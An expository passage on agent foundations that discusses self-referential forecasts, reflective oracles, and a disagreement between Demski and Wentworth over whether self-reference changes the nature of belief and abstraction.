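A model can also affect the thing it describes. Such cases are a good test of Wentworth's claim because none of his basic examples involves them. Suppose 100 drivers can take one of two routes. If $a$ drivers take route A, the trip takes $10 + a/5$ minutes, and if $b$ drivers take route B, it takes $15 + b/10$ minutes. A navigation service is meant to recommend the faster route, and everyone follows its advice.

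| Advice | Minutes on A | Minutes on B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone take A | 30 | 15 |
| Everyone take B | 10 | 25 |
| Half take each | 20 | 20 |

If the service advises everyone to take the same route, the other route becomes faster. Only an even split makes both routes equally fast, so that no driver has a reason to ignore the advice. The service could come close to this by choosing each driver's route at random. The number of drivers on A would then typically differ from 50 by about 5, which changes the time on A by about a minute.

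Ordinary abstraction handles this example well. The service only needs to track how many drivers take each route, not which drivers they are. It must also include its own advice as a variable, much as economists had to include expected inflation to meet the Lucas critique. It can then search for a forecast that remains true after everyone hears it. Wentworth used traffic maps to make this point in 2019, and he expects the rules for such forecasts to follow from a theory of maps that don't affect what they describe.

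Demski and Garrabrant imagine mapping a road whose builders will look at the map and then build the road somewhere else. No definite map can be right, but a forecast that gives probabilities can be, as long as the builders see only the probabilities. For example, a forecast of one half is correct if the builders turn left when the forecast probability of left is below one half, turn right when it is above one half, and toss a coin when it is exactly one half.

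This is roughly the idea behind *reflective oracles*, a mathematical device that lets agents reason about one another by answering questions randomly when a definite answer would produce a paradox. Agents that use them still need unlimited computing power.

Some forecasts come true because people act on them. If depositors hear that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, but if they hear that it is safe, they leave their money there and it survives. Either forecast would be accurate, so a forecaster can't use accuracy to choose between them. Demski similarly warned Wentworth that anyone choosing a map has to consider its effects.

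### The disagreement between Demski and Wentworth

Demski's main objection was that self-reference may change what kind of thing a belief is. If a map doesn't affect the world, it makes sense to treat each statement on it as basically true or false, with probabilities for what we don't know. Paradoxes may call for a different logic. The probability of one-half in the road example comes from the way the road depends on the forecast, not from ordinary ignorance, and Demski suspected that these two kinds of probability are fundamentally different. If so, the definition of abstraction might have to change too. He allowed that a theory built without self-reference could be right, but he thought self-reference would provide useful constraints early on, because many tempting simplifications work only without it.

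Wentworth agreed that this was the right problem to worry about but was more confident that the answer would look like probability. He thought throwing information away might connect the two kinds, and gave the example of someone who rolls two dice and wants to forget only their sum. Remembering the difference between the dice isn't safe, because a difference of 5 means a 1 and a 6, so the sum must be 7.

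A reader worked out a method for forgetting the sum of two dice completely while remembering as much as possible about the roll. For each possible sum from 2 to 12, the method picks at random a pair of dice values with that sum. It then replaces the pair for the actual sum with the actual roll, and stores only the list of 11 pairs. The list reveals nothing about the sum, but it rules out the other 25 of the 36 possible rolls. It keeps about 1.9 of the original 5.2 bits, which is the maximum possible.

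The example shows that an agent can have a reason to randomise its beliefs even when nothing reacts to them. It doesn't show that this randomness is the same as the randomness in the road example, so Demski's objection still stands.

They also disagreed about where to start. Wentworth wanted to understand an agent that takes in information once, makes one decision and stops. He pointed out that people could see that cats pursue goals long before anyone knew how cats had evolved. Demski preferred to start with learning. An agent that can't work out all the consequences of its beliefs shouldn't expect to get any particular decision right, but it can improve over time. In logical induction, for example, beliefs may be inconsistent at any given moment but become more consistent as the algorithm runs. Demski added that researchers had already studied single decisions much more, so the easier discoveries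 were probably elsewhere. But he didn't think Wentworth was making a mistake, and encouraged him to continue if he was making progress.

Later work gives each of them some support. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds self-reference into its agents, which are uncertain about themselves as well as the world and predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it cooperates in the problem of the two identical robots, where cooperating is irrational under the standard theory. Including self-reference therefore changed what counted as a rational choice, as Demski might have expected, but the agents' beliefs are still ordinary probabilities, as Wentworth expected.

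Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to ensure that the true world, including the other agents, is always among the possibilities their agents consider. This restores realizability, which isn't guaranteed for an agent with a small memory. Their theory covers self-reference for idealised agents that don't have to leave anything out of their models. Wentworth starts with agents that must leave things out, and postpones self-reference.
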